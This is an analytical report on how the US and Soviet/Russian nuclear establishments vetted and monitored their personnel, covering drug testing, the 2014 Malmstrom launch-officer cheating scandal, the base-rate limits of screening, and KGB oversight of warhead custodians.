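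GAO also found weaknesses in the entry screening. It visited only four sites, so its findings may not describe the whole program. At one site it read 54 personnel records and found six people who had used drugs before joining. One had admitted smoking marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school, and the file did not explain why the certifying official had accepted him. The directive gave officials little guidance on how serious or recent such behavior had to be to disqualify someone. A draft revision set a limit of six experiments with marijuana, which would have excluded him, but the current manual again leaves the decision to the commander.

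Background checks after certification also varied by service. The Army reinvestigated everyone in a critical post every five years, and the Air Force did so only for military members. The Navy had no such requirement, seven years after the arrest of John Walker, who had spied from inside its program.

### A drug ring that testing could not find

Drug testing also has gaps that users can learn about. Dumas warned in 2001 that the military had no affordable way to screen large numbers of urine samples for LSD, and that its campaign against other drugs might have pushed some users toward LSD. The drug is also easy to conceal and can cause flashbacks long after the last dose.

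In December 2006 the Pentagon dropped LSD from its standard drug tests because only four of 2.1 million samples had tested positive for it in three years. Robert Burns of the Associated Press reported this in May 2018, in an investigation of drug use at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which operates about a third of America's land-based nuclear missiles. Burns used court-martial records to describe a ring of airmen who had taken LSD and other drugs off duty in 2015 and 2016. Many of them belonged to the force that guarded the missiles.

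The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Prosecutors did not accuse any of them of taking drugs on duty, but one admitted that he could not have responded to a nuclear security emergency if recalled while under the influence. Investigators discovered the ring in March 2016 after one member slipped up on social media.

By the end of that year the Air Force no longer kept its guards in the PRP, so the case may be better evidence about nuclear vetting in general than about the PRP. Several people knew about the drug use, but its discovery did not depend on any of them reporting it or on a routine urine test.

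### Certified people, failed procedure

Serious failures can also happen when vetting works as intended. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were supposed to load unarmed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, but mistakenly included six with live nuclear warheads. The plane sat overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next morning. The warheads were out of proper custody for about 36 hours before a crew at Barksdale noticed them.

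The Air Force's investigation, which Major General Richard Newton presented that October, found several missed checks. The handlers did not properly inspect the missiles in storage, the control center did not verify their status, and the aircraft's navigator examined only the missiles under one wing, which were the unarmed ones. Each person could assume that someone else had already checked. A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had been declining for more than a decade.

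The people involved could have made these mistakes while sober, mentally stable and loyal, because skipping steps had become ordinary in their unit. A commander who compared any one of them with their colleagues would have seen nothing unusual. The Air Force withdrew PRP certification from 65 airmen afterward, which would have made the program look more active in 2007, but the removals came too late to prevent the mistakes.

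### Rare dangers and false alarms

One response to such cases is to test everyone more thoroughly. How well this works depends on the base rate, meaning how common the problem is before anyone is tested.

In a hypothetical nuclear force of 10,000 people, 10 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 8 of the dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones (5% of 9,990), so only about 1 in 60 of those flagged would be dangerous. A commander who removed everyone flagged would lose about a twentieth of the force, and 2 dangerous people would remain.

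The test's errors are often not random, since an anxious person may fail and a calm liar may pass every time they take it. If the errors were random, repeating the test on the people it flagged would help, and about 6 dangerous people and 25 harmless ones would fail twice.

The same test, given to everyone, is much more useful for finding common problems such as illness or heavy drinking than for finding the rare saboteur. Abrams wanted the PRP to give every candidate a standard psychological questionnaire, and cited a study of 11,000 naval recruits in which 8.7% were discharged for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment. At that rate, 870 people in a force of 10,000 would have a serious problem. With the accuracy assumed above, the test would find about 700 of them and wrongly flag about 460 others, so most of the people it flagged would need attention.

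The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, applied this reasoning to polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Department of Energy had asked for the study because it was using polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, it would also implicate about 1,600 innocent people. If they set it to implicate only about 40 innocent people, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

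The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It found that they distinguished lies from truth well above chance when examiners asked about a specific incident, such as a theft. Screening is harder because the questions have to be vaguer and almost everyone is innocent. The committee accepted that the prospect of a polygraph might deter some people or prompt confessions, but warned that agencies might trust a passed test too much and relax other precautions. A spy who passed could then be harder to catch than one who was never tested.

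### What supervisors notice

Civilian nuclear plants publish the kind of data that the PRP does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, requires "fitness-for-duty" programs that test workers for drugs and alcohol. Some tests are random, and others are "for cause," meaning they were ordered for a specific reason.

According to the NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 1999*, 140 of 54,457 random tests that year were positive, or about one in 390 (0.26%). For-cause tests were positive in 120 of 736 cases (16.3%), but that total includes 230 tests that plants ordered after accidents, all of which were negative. The 120 positives came from the 506 tests ordered because of a worker's observed behavior, a rate of about one in four (23.7%).

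The pattern has lasted. The most recent full breakdown appears to be in the NRC's *Operating Experience in 2018 and Policy Considerations* (2019), a staff presentation of draft figures. It counts tests after accidents and other events separately:

| Reason for test | Positive in 1999 | Positive in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 140 of 54,457 (0.26%) | 210 of 56,897 (0.37%) |
| Observed behavior or other cause | 120 of 506 (23.7%) | 76 of 434 (17.5%) |
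| Accident or other event | 0 of 230 | 2 of 496 (0.4%) |

Small changes between years mean little. The positive rate on random tests had already jumped to 0.39% in 2000, according to the NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000*.

Observation works because it raises the base rate among the people tested. Hardly any of 10,000 people tested at random will have the problem. When supervisors pick out people who smell of alcohol or careful workers who have become erratic, about one in five has it, and a fairly ordinary test is then enough to tell which ones. Observation probably helps less with disloyalty, which need not affect how someone walks, talks or works.

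Random testing still found more people in total than observation did, in both 1999 and 2018. Because plants choose workers for it without regard to suspicion, the results also provide an estimate that observation cannot, of how many users are still on the job. In 1999, the number of random tests equaled half the plants' workforce, which implies about 109,000 workers. If 0.26% of them would have tested positive on any given day, that is about 280 people. Supervisors' observations led to 120 positive tests in the entire year. Some of the 280 would have shown no signs for supervisors to notice, because traces of marijuana can remain in urine long after its effects have worn off.

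The true number was probably higher, because some people cheat. In 2018 the NRC recorded 298 attempts to defeat a test, 31% of all drug-testing violations. In 2022 it recorded 264, just under 30%, according to the NRC's *Program Updates* (2023). These figures include only the attempts that plants detected. Most involved contractors seeking access to a plant for the first time, so cheating is mainly a weakness of entry screening. People with more responsibility also had problems. Between 1990 and 1999, plants reported 103 significant fitness-for-duty events involving reactor operators and 14 involving staff of the testing programs.

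The NRC's proposed rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), would let plants use saliva for every kind of drug test. Workers usually give urine samples in private, where they can substitute synthetic urine, but a collector can watch someone give saliva. The NRC also proposed halving the random testing rate to 25% a year for most plant employees, on the grounds that they test positive much less often than contractors. Reactor operators, guards and others in critical jobs would stay at 50%.

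An earlier reduction in random testing gives some support for this. When the NRC halved the testing rate industry-wide in 1994, the share of positive results rose from 0.23% to 0.28%, then stayed between 0.26% and 0.32% for the rest of the decade. Fewer tests did not lead to a surge in drug use, although plants found fewer users because they tested half as often.

The proposals would also allow a medical professional to assess a worker by video when someone suspects impairment. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a trained person would still have to be in the room, partly because a remote professional could not smell alcohol.

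## Why did vetted missile officers at Malmstrom cover for one another?

Observation helps only if the people who notice a problem tell someone who will act on it. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which operates 150 nuclear missiles, dozens of launch officers cheated on their proficiency tests or knew that others were cheating. Commanders had certified all of them under the PRP. The cheating went on for two years, and agents discovered it only because they were looking for something else.

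### From a drug inquiry to test answers

In August 2013 the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations was looking into drug use by two young officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their phones held messages to or from 11 officers at six other bases about ecstasy, amphetamines and other drugs, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Some of these officers belonged to missile crews at Malmstrom. When agents searched phones there, they found answers to the crews' monthly tests.

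Launch officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. The tests covered missile operations, code handling, and "emergency war orders," the messages that would direct a crew to launch. Burns (2014) reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that investigators nicknamed four junior officers "the librarians" because most exchanges of answers went through them. They sent answers to other crew members in text messages and photographs. Ten officers sent or received a classified answer without safeguards, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. All four librarians hired lawyers, so investigators could not interview them. Three of the four were also under investigation for drugs.

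The published counts differ because the case kept growing. In January 2014 the Air Force said that it had implicated 34 officers, as Garamone reported in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, and later that month it raised the number to 92. By March 27 the total was 100. The transcript of that day's briefing, the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), gives enough detail to divide them up:

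| Status on March 27, 2014 | Officers |
|---|---|
| Facing discipline from their commanders | 82 |
| Still under investigation by special agents, eight of them over classified material | 9 |
| Cleared | 9 |
| Total | 100 |

The often-quoted figure of 79 comes from a report that Lieutenant General James Holmes completed in February, when commanders had received only 88 of the cases. Holmes cleared nine officers and found that the other 79 had cheated, some once and some many times, or had known about it and kept silent. Commanders later received three more cases, which accounts for the 82. The 91 officers whom investigators did not clear were almost half of Malmstrom's roughly 200 launch officers.

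The Air Force also removed nine leaders from their posts and moved them to staff jobs, though none had taken part in the cheating. They were the commander and deputy commander of the group that oversaw the launch crews, the commanders of its three missile squadrons and its support squadron, two directors of operations, and the officer responsible for standards and evaluation. Colonel Robert Stanley, who commanded the whole missile wing, resigned. He had been nominated for promotion to general days before the scandal broke.

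Most of the launch officers kept their careers, at least at first. Lowther, a member of Holmes's team, reported in *A year later* (2015) that after a year 16 had lost pay and received reprimands, and most of the others had received milder administrative penalties. The drug cases ended more severely, with the Air Force dismissing three Malmstrom lieutenants (Tabish, *Third Officer Dismissed from Air Force in Drug Case*, 2015). One of them admitted taking ecstasy five times between January 2013 and February 2014 while assigned to a missile squadron (Air Force Times, *Malmstrom officer found guilty of drug use*, 2015). The scandal became public before that period ended.

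### Perfect scores and mixed messages

Holmes's team concluded that the officers cheated to get perfect scores. Commanders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone, so an officer with an honest 95% could lose out to one with 100%. A promotion could also mean less time underground. Crew members worked about eight 24-hour shifts a month in the launch centers, while instructors worked two, according to the Department of Defense's *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014). None of the 15 trainees in a discussion with investigators wanted to be a missile officer.

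Hardly anyone could have met the standard without cheating. An officer who knew 98% of the material would get a perfect score on a 30-question test only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Even an officer who knew 99.5% of it would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of perfect scores on all 36 tests in a year. Commanders who saw long runs of perfect scores had good reason to be suspicious, even if no one reported cheating.

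Some leaders probably suspected that crew members were helping one another. Holmes's report described leaders who demanded integrity and high scores "while tacitly condoning" this help. In a survey for the investigation, 60.2% of the missile officers who responded agreed to some degree that squadron leaders knew of improper behavior, and another 10.4% declined to answer the question. The investigators nevertheless concluded that no commander knew about the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom. Both findings could be true if squadron leaders had helped one another as young officers, assumed that crews still did, and avoided finding out more.

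In Northern Public Radio's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014), seven of eight former missile officers, who had served over several decades, admitted to some kind of cheating. Edward Warren, who served at F.E. Warren Air Force Base from 2009 to 2013, said senior officers would check a junior colleague's answers before the colleague handed in the test and point out which ones to look at again. Before he reached his first base, an instructor had told him to expect cheating. Holmes's team likewise found that instructors had "conditioned" trainees to expect help.

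Wilson, the general in charge of the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, gave more weight to the four librarians. He told reporters that the incident would probably never have happened without them, and that investigators had found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. The evidence that nobody cheated there is weak. Investigators held focus groups at those bases, and Wilson asked every crew member to disclose any knowledge of compromised tests, as the PRP required. Nobody outside Malmstrom did. But he was asking officers to report their friends, which the officers at Malmstrom had failed to do, and the Air Force did not search phones at the other bases.

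The librarians' role probably explains how far and how fast the answers spread, but not why everyone else accepted them. Three quarters of the accused were lieutenants, too new to have invented the custom. The Navy also had a cheating case that winter, involving about 30 sailors at a school for reactor operators in Charleston, South Carolina, which had no connection with the four officers at Malmstrom. The external reviewers found that the two cases had remarkably similar causes, since in both places a test of competence had come to decide people's careers.

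### The arithmetic of silence

Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that things could have been very different "if one person had spoken up." In his resignation letter, Stanley complained that not even "one solitary airman" had done so. Both treated the silence as a series of individual failures, but it is unlikely that so many officers stayed silent independently of one another.

If each of the 79 officers had a 5% chance of reporting the cheating to someone who would act, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.95⁷⁹, or about 1.7%. For total silence to be as likely as not, each officer's chance of reporting would have to be below 1%. If only 40 of the officers knew enough to report it, the chance of total silence at the 5% rate would be about 13%.

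Silence becomes much more likely if the officers influenced one another. Suppose 80% of units have a norm against reporting cheats that is so strong that nobody reports them. In the other 20%, each officer has a 25% chance of reporting. The average officer still has a 5% chance of reporting, but the chance that a group of 79 stays silent is now about 80%. Adding more officers who could report would barely change that.

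Luck is a poor explanation for the silence at Malmstrom, because the former officers described the same silence at different bases and in different decades. A single case could have been luck, since even an unlikely silence may occur somewhere, and the public never hears of the bases where someone reports a problem early.

Vetting individuals cannot detect a norm of covering for one another, because the norm may not affect a person until after certification. Suppose a Lieutenant Hanley joins a Malmstrom crew in 2012. She has never cheated on anything and passes her interview honestly. In her first month, a senior officer glances at her test and tells her to look again at question 11. She corrects her answer, and her commander sees only her excellent scores. From then on, she cannot report the custom without reporting herself.

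Reporting also gets harder with time. In her first week, Hanley would risk only her friendships by speaking up. After a year, she would also have to explain her silence and about 36 test papers of her own. The investigators treated knowing and saying nothing as misconduct, which gives a newcomer a good reason to report at once but gives someone who has been silent for six months a reason to stay silent. Leniency for the first person to come forward would help, although a serious offender might escape punishment by confessing first.

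*Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) also argues that the cheating was due more to the organization than to the officers' character. It draws on the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which student volunteers playing guards mistreated others playing prisoners. That experiment is weak support, because critics later found that the researchers had coached the guards. The survey and the former officers' accounts support the paper's conclusion better. The paper also notes that staff at Malmstrom both wrote and took the tests, so no outsider was in a position to notice a problem.

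### Could the officers do the job anyway?

The officers' best defense is that the tests measured little of importance. Crews work from checklists and do not have to recite procedures from memory. Instructors also watched them every month in a launch simulator, where, according to the former officers, crews performed well without cheating. Lowther wrote that "none cheated to pass an exam," and Wilson agreed that none had needed the answers to pass. The external reviewers found that the tests affected careers far more than their value as tests justified.

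This is fairly convincing about competence, but with some caveats. An officer's score with the answers in hand cannot show what the officer would have scored without them, and investigators never interviewed the four people who knew most about which officers had asked for help. Simulator results were not always reassuring either. Commanders at Minot took 17 launch officers off duty for two months in spring 2013, after an inspection that included some marginal simulator performances.

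The defense is much weaker on reliability. The PRP requires integrity as well as skill, and these officers repeatedly deceived their commanders and in some cases sent classified material over personal phones. An officer who covers for a friend's cheating on a test would probably still report a friend who tampered with the launch equipment. Drinking, drug use and depression are harder cases, because reporting them would certainly hurt a colleague and staying silent might never hurt anyone. A custom of protecting one another's careers does the most damage in these cases, where commanders most depend on colleagues to speak up.

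### What the reviewers made of the program

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two broader reviews in 2014. Pentagon official Madelyn Creedon and Rear Admiral Peter Fanta led the internal one, and retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey led the external one. According to GAO, the internal reviewers found that many senior leaders were unaware of problems that units had already described in their self-assessments.

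The external reviewers judged the PRP "enormously wasteful, harmful" and unable to achieve its purpose. They thought it had changed from a way for commanders to know their people into a search through medical records. Units suspended people for a sprained ankle, a broken finger or an eye exam. At one group of sites, medical staff reread every new arrival's entire record, which could delay that person's work by six to eight weeks. Commanders did this largely to avoid criticism from inspectors, who audited the records for mistakes.

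These procedures led some conscientious crew members to skip medical treatment, to avoid a suspension that would burden their colleagues. Others claimed to be stressed to escape unpleasant duty, a practice crews called "playing the card." Commanders told the reviewers that they worried far more about stress from work, family and money than about medicines, but most of the paperwork concerned medicines.

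All this effort revealed little of what was happening at Malmstrom. The Center for Public Integrity reported that fewer than 30 Air Force officers lost their certification for critical bomber and missile posts in 2013, and that only four of those cases involved drugs. An outside review that April rated the force "thoroughly professional," according to PBS NewsHour's *Cheating nuclear force rated thoroughly professional 2013*.

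The external reviewers wanted commanders to rely on their own judgment again, suspend people only for an actual reason, and stop doing more than the Pentagon's rules required. That would give them more time with their crews. But Malmstrom's squadron leaders were the people best placed to notice the cheating, and most of the officers surveyed believed those leaders had noticed it. Giving such commanders more discretion helps only if they want to know what their crews are doing and can learn bad news without endangering their own careers. The Air Force's removal of nine leaders for failing to notice may have encouraged their successors to look harder, but it may also have taught them that a scandal in their unit would end their command however it came to light.

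### What changed, and whether it lasted

The Air Force changed the tests first. It began recording only whether crews passed or failed, then replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session in which crews could make mistakes without losing their certification. It also shifted $160 million to the missile force and added more than 700 posts there, including officers to work between squadron commanders and young crews. These changes removed much of the reason to cheat, so they probably helped more than further instruction on integrity would have.

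The Pentagon rewrote the PRP manual in January 2015. Under the new version, commanders no longer had to decertify someone temporarily as soon as they received information that appeared to justify removal. The military also reduced the program to nine essential elements, including continuous monitoring by peers, supervisors and the commander. Inspectors now spend less time auditing records and more time asking staff how they would handle realistic cases.

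The reasons for some of the old exclusions no longer applied. In early 2016 the Air Force reconsidered 3,167 guards it had earlier disqualified or decertified and found 2,628 of them eligible. But it was short of guards at the time, so it also had a motive to be lenient.

Evidence on whether the reforms lasted is patchy. By April 2017 the Pentagon had closed 77 of the 247 detailed recommendations from the two reviews, and Air Force officials told GAO they had not yet studied how well the new rules for guards were working. In 2021 GAO found that nuclear personnel still reported difficulties in areas the reforms were meant to fix, and that the military's surveys of unit climate measured morale imperfectly.

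The drug ring at F.E. Warren is more troubling because its members kept it secret until 2016, after officials had spent two years urging people to speak up. But many of them were guards, and the testing reforms had been aimed at launch officers. In November 2024, the Air Force removed the commander of missile maintenance at Malmstrom after an investigation (Military.com, *Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation*, 2024). The removal could mean that problems persist or that the Air Force now acts on them sooner.

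The Air Force abolished the tests that officers had cheated on, so a lack of new cheating cases would prove little about peer reporting. A better measure would be how often certified people report a colleague before an investigator or a drug test exposes the problem. The services do not appear to publish that figure.

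## How did the Soviet Union choose and watch the people who held its warheads?

The Soviet Union divided its nuclear work among separate organizations, whereas at Malmstrom everyone who could have reported the cheating belonged to the same missile wing as the cheats. The atomic ministry built the warheads, and a secretive part of the defense ministry, eventually named the 12th Main Directorate, stored and maintained them. The missile, air, naval and ground forces had the missiles and aircraft, and the General Staff sent out the orders and codes for using the weapons. The KGB, the state security service, vetted people in all of these organizations and recruited informers among them.

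Much less evidence exists about the Soviet system than about the American one. Abrams could find no written Soviet guidelines on nuclear personnel in 1991, and most of what has appeared since comes from veterans, former officials and a few declassified military papers.

### From the atomic ministry to the military

The people who built the first Soviet warheads also had custody of them. Bukharin recounts in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that state security generals held key posts in the early bomb project under Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief. In 1953, the year Beria fell from power, the project became a ministry and was given a deliberately bland name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building.

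The military's share of the work grew slowly. Verkhovtsev (2011), in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Security of Nuclear Weapons"), traces the directorate he once headed to a special department that the General Staff set up on September 4, 1947. Two years later the defense ministry built its Sixth Directorate on this department to oversee the design and testing of weapons. The atomic administration kept control of storage and raised its own military units for the purpose, and the ministry that succeeded it then took over storage. In 1958 that ministry handed the central depots to the military, along with their warheads, equipment and training centers. Until then, for almost nine years after the first Soviet test, the forces that would have used the bombs had depended on another ministry to supply them. Verkhovtsev dates the transfer both to the start of 1958 and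 to August, perhaps because it took several months.

The Federation of American Scientists gives a different history on its page *12th Main Directorate*, in which the civilian and military bodies merged soon after the 1949 test. Verkhovtsev's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and comes from an insider.

### Did the KGB hold the warheads?

Western writers long believed that the KGB kept custody of the warheads well after 1958. FAS's *Special Departments in the Armed Forces*, with data from May 1989, cites unnamed Western sources for the claim that the KGB stored and transported them until the late 1960s.

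Nikolai Beloborodov, the Soviet officer who headed the nuclear arsenal in Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962, describes a smaller role for the KGB. In his memoir, *The War was Averted*, he writes that the 12th Main Directorate organized the nuclear side of the operation and that its own troops assembled, transported and maintained the warheads. By his account, the KGB controlled the secure area near Murmansk where the warhead trains arrived, and counterintelligence officers helped hide the convoys in Cuba.

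These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because custody includes both holding a weapon and guarding it. A Western analyst who learned that KGB guards surrounded a nuclear site could reasonably have concluded that the KGB held the warheads inside. Security troops had certainly guarded the early weapons complex, with 1,400 of them at the Sarov design center in 1947. Most likely, the directorate's engineers held the stored warheads from 1958, while the KGB still guarded at least some of the places the warheads passed through in the early 1960s.

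It is unclear when the KGB gave up that guard duty. Verkhovtsev does not mention the KGB, but a former head of the directorate writing its official history might well have left it out. The KGB's annual report for 1967, which Bukharin quotes, describes its officers camouflaging warhead depots against satellites. This shows that the KGB was still involved, but not that it held the warheads. By the 1970s the military was guarding at least one large depot itself. Saichuk, in *Soviet nuclear support troops (“mute” troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, lists the units at Makarov-1 in Ukraine, including a battalion for guards and electrified fences. The list includes ensigns, a rank the Soviet army introduced in 1972, so it describes the depot in that year or later.

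### Choosing the people

Bukharin writes that in the atomic industry, people already in the program recommended candidates, and state security investigated the candidates' backgrounds. Communist Party bodies, from the Central Committee down to the regions, controlled the process together with the government.

According to FAS, the KGB's "special departments" in the armed forces handled security clearances and could read personnel files. Anyone who worked on warheads therefore almost certainly had their political record checked, though it is harder to say how strictly officials applied the check. Abrams reported that only intelligent recruits with "sound" political backgrounds went to demanding duties such as the missile forces and the air force, but he relied on one book by a journalist and was describing the people who would fire the weapons. The directorate's custodians may have faced different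 standards.

The evidence that candidates had to belong to the party or the Komsomol, its youth organization, is weaker still. Party control over hiring makes a preference for members plausible, but neither Verkhovtsev nor Beloborodov mentions membership as a requirement. Most career officers belonged to one or the other, so requiring membership would have excluded few candidates.

Abrams also wrote that the Soviet Union selected nuclear personnel by ethnicity, and that Russians held most of the sensitive posts although they were barely half the population. He cited a private communication from one academic and a newspaper quotation from another. Even if Russians did hold most of these posts, that would not show that officials preferred them, because Russians were overrepresented among career officers generally. If 70% of the qualified officers were Russian, for example, officials who ignored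 ethnicity would still have given Russians about 70% of the posts. A preference is plausible because the state worried about nationalism in its republics, but nobody has published an order or personnel figures that would prove it.

Verkhovtsev writes that by the mid-1960s the directorate had an orderly system for selecting and training engineers, who had to learn the design and safety rules before working on a warhead. He also describes psychological selection, polygraphs and drug tests, but as practices in use in 2011. For the Soviet period, Abrams concluded only that monitoring like that of the American PRP was "probably" in place, because Soviet military writers in the mid-1980s were stressing the value of psychological tests.

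Heavy drinking was a common problem that such monitoring could find and a clean political file would not have revealed. Abrams cites an estimate that officers and noncommissioned officers may have made up more than three quarters of the alcoholics and heavy drinkers in the Soviet forces.

### Living under watch

Makarov-1 was a depot and a closed military town of 3,200 residents, 937 of them children. The town had a school, a kindergarten, a hospital and a KGB office. A 17-kilometer fence surrounded the guarded area. By Saichuk's figures, about 700 of the roughly 860 service members were conscripts, whom officers had little time to get to know. Most conscripts presumably never touched a warhead, because the directorate restricted that work to a small group.

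The people who built the warheads lived under similar rules in ten closed cities that appeared on no map. Censors read all their mail. In the early years, residents could leave only for work, or occasionally for medical treatment or a family emergency. After the rules loosened in the 1950s, the authorities paid a bonus of half a month's salary to residents who spent their vacations inside the fence, according to Bukharin.

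In military units, the special departments listened to telephone calls, read letters and relied on informers recruited from the ranks. Across the country, the KGB had about 166,000 informers in the late 1960s, nearly three for each of its officers. American peer reporting, by contrast, is an open duty that applies to everyone, so a whole unit can quietly agree to ignore it, as the officers at Malmstrom did. An informer has already agreed to report and does so in secret, without having to break openly with friends. But colleagues who know that informers exist, and not who they are, have good reason to confide in nobody, which makes it harder to learn that someone is exhausted or depressed.

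The directorate hid from the rest of the military too. In the mid-1960s the chief of staff of the Kyiv Military District reported that his headquarters did not correspond with the directorate's units and lacked accurate information about their real names and locations. Other soldiers called these units the "mute" troops. In Scripps News's *This Russian Force Stands Between Putin And A Nuclear Strike*, Bill Moon, a former US official who later worked with the directorate, said that its people could not be photographed and that Russians were not allowed to say its name. The directorate now advertises for recruits, and it asks applicants for "absolute reliability" in its leaflet on contract service, *Служба по контракту в 12 Главном управлении Министерства обороны Российской Федерации* (12 ГУ МО, 2026).

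### What an unauthorized launch would have required

Suppose that in the 1970s the commander of a ground-forces missile brigade decided to fire a nuclear missile without orders. He had missiles and trained crews, but would still have needed to do the following:

1. **Get a warhead released.** In peacetime a depot could issue one only on a written order from the Chief of the General Staff. The commander would have had to forge the order or win over the head of the depot.
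2. **Get it out of the store.** Few people could enter, and a log recorded who went in, when and for how long. Verkhovtsev describes a rule that teams work on warheads in groups of at least three, checking each step against written instructions.
3. **Move it.** A convoy from the warhead unit, with special vehicles, cranes, radios and guards, had to meet the missile brigade at an agreed place.
4. **Fit it to the missile.** Crews from the warhead unit did this and made the final preparations.
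5. **Unlock it, if it had a lock.** Abrams was unsure whether the shorter-range Soviet weapons had electronic locks.

Each accomplice would have raised the risk of exposure. If one person in ten informed for the KGB, a plotter who approached six people would have had a 47% chance of approaching at least one informer (1 − 0.9⁶). With 15 people, the chance would have been 79%. The true share of informers in these units is unknown, but any plot that spanned more than one organization would have needed more accomplices than one within a single crew.

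The steps were divided differently for aircraft. For a chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), Nikolai Sokov interviewed a navigator whose regiment near Khabarovsk went on alert in August 1991. The directorate's staff loaded the bombs, and a team from the storage site was to carry out the first arming step before takeoff. The crew had received the codes in an envelope and would have completed the arming in the air, so nobody outside the aircraft could have stopped them from using the bomb after takeoff.

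Long-range missiles on alert already carried their warheads, so the main barrier was the command system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reconstructs the late Soviet procedure, while acknowledging that almost no open information exists. The country's leader, as supreme commander, first had to issue a preliminary command that connected the links of the system. The early-warning network then had to register an attack. Only then could the leader give the launch order, which the General Staff would pass on with a code to authenticate it and further codes to release the missiles. To strike first, the leader and the defense minister would have had to order the General Staff's command post to generate the attack signal by hand, so the leader could not start a nuclear war alone. Missile crews did not have the codes they needed to launch.

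Submarines may have been an exception. Bruno Tertrais writes in the same volume as Sokov that until the early 1990s, Soviet missile submarine commanders were technically able to launch without outside input. This is hard to reconcile with a system that sent release codes to submarines, unless the codes were procedural and did not physically unlock anything.

### What the separation cost

Warhead officers could hold to the rules even against the most senior commanders. In late 1975 Viktor Kulikov, the Chief of the General Staff, visited a missile division and told its warhead base to deliver four warheads. Kulikov was the one man whose signature would have authorized the delivery, but he had not put the order in writing, so the head of the base refused. He asked to speak to Kulikov alone and explained the procedure, and Kulikov conceded. Saichuk tells this story to show how little senior commanders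 knew about the warhead troops, but it also shows a subordinate enforcing the procedure.

A year later Lieutenant General Armenopolov, who led an army in Belarus, got much further. He visited his warhead store with people whom the local KGB officer had not approved, and found that 90% of the vehicles for carrying and loading missiles had flat tires. He declared an alert and ordered six warheads delivered to his missile brigade within four hours. When the KGB officer threatened to report him, Armenopolov posted his signals chief at the communications console to stop anyone from contacting the district or Moscow.

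No vehicle could leave for 14 hours. If Armenopolov meant live warheads, he was breaking the rule on written orders, and Saichuk does not mention anyone refusing the way the base commander did in 1975. The warheads may have stayed in their store more because the trucks broke down than because of the KGB. Afterward the army's leadership dismissed the commander of the warhead unit, so units attached to field armies were evidently less independent than the central depots.

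The flat tires were ordinary neglect, but secrecy helped it last, because only four senior members of the army's command were allowed inside and could have noticed. Keeping warheads apart from the forces that would use them also slowed units that were trying to do their jobs. In a 1979 exercise, a warhead convoy and a missile brigade got lost on the way to a deliberately inconspicuous meeting place and had too few radios to find each other. Planners later chose crossroads as meeting places. Bulgarian forces practiced for years with helicopters that could not lift a warhead, because nobody had told them what one weighed. During the Cuban crisis, Beloborodov's troops reduced the delay by moving some warheads closer to the most distant units, which gave up part of the protection that distance provided.

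Units could hide embarrassing facts even from an organization full of informers. In February 1982, officers of a warhead unit in western Ukraine destroyed a special storage vehicle in a fire during a demonstration because they had been keeping gasoline cans in its warhead compartment. They concealed the loss, and their commanders learned of it only in 1986. Informers may have failed to report it, or the KGB may have known and kept quiet, since its main interest was in spies and political dissent. The fire casts doubt on Verkhovtsev's claim that Soviet and Russian warheads have never had an accident, as does the loss of the *K-219*, a submarine that sank in the Atlantic in 1986 with nuclear missiles aboard.

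Secret watchers are useful against plots by people below them only if they report what they learn to someone who can act on it. The KGB also controlled the leader's bodyguards and communications, and no rival service watched the KGB's chairman closely enough to stop him from joining the defense minister in the coup of August 1991.

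## What happened to Russia's nuclear custodians when the state could not pay them?

The coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up, leaving behind about 27,000 nuclear weapons. The 12th Main Directorate still had its engineers, guards and rules, but it now depended on a Russian government that often could not pay its staff. Soviet officials had vetted the engineers and guards at a time when such staff had a steady income, high status and few ways to meet a foreign buyer.

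That December, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets had at least 25,000 weapons and kept control of 99% of them, as many as 250 could still escape their control. None did, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), a collection of declassified documents.

### Poverty behind the fence

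The clearest records of hardship concern warhead designers. On July 30, 1993, Russia's atomic energy minister told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at two design centers, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had not been paid for July. In June 1995 the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee warned that poverty was driving specialists at Arzamas-16 "to desperation" and endangering the safety of the arsenal. Kudrik (1997) reported for the environmental group Bellona that staff there and in several other closed cities protested on September 16, 1997, after three months without pay. They gathered after work because they were not allowed to strike.

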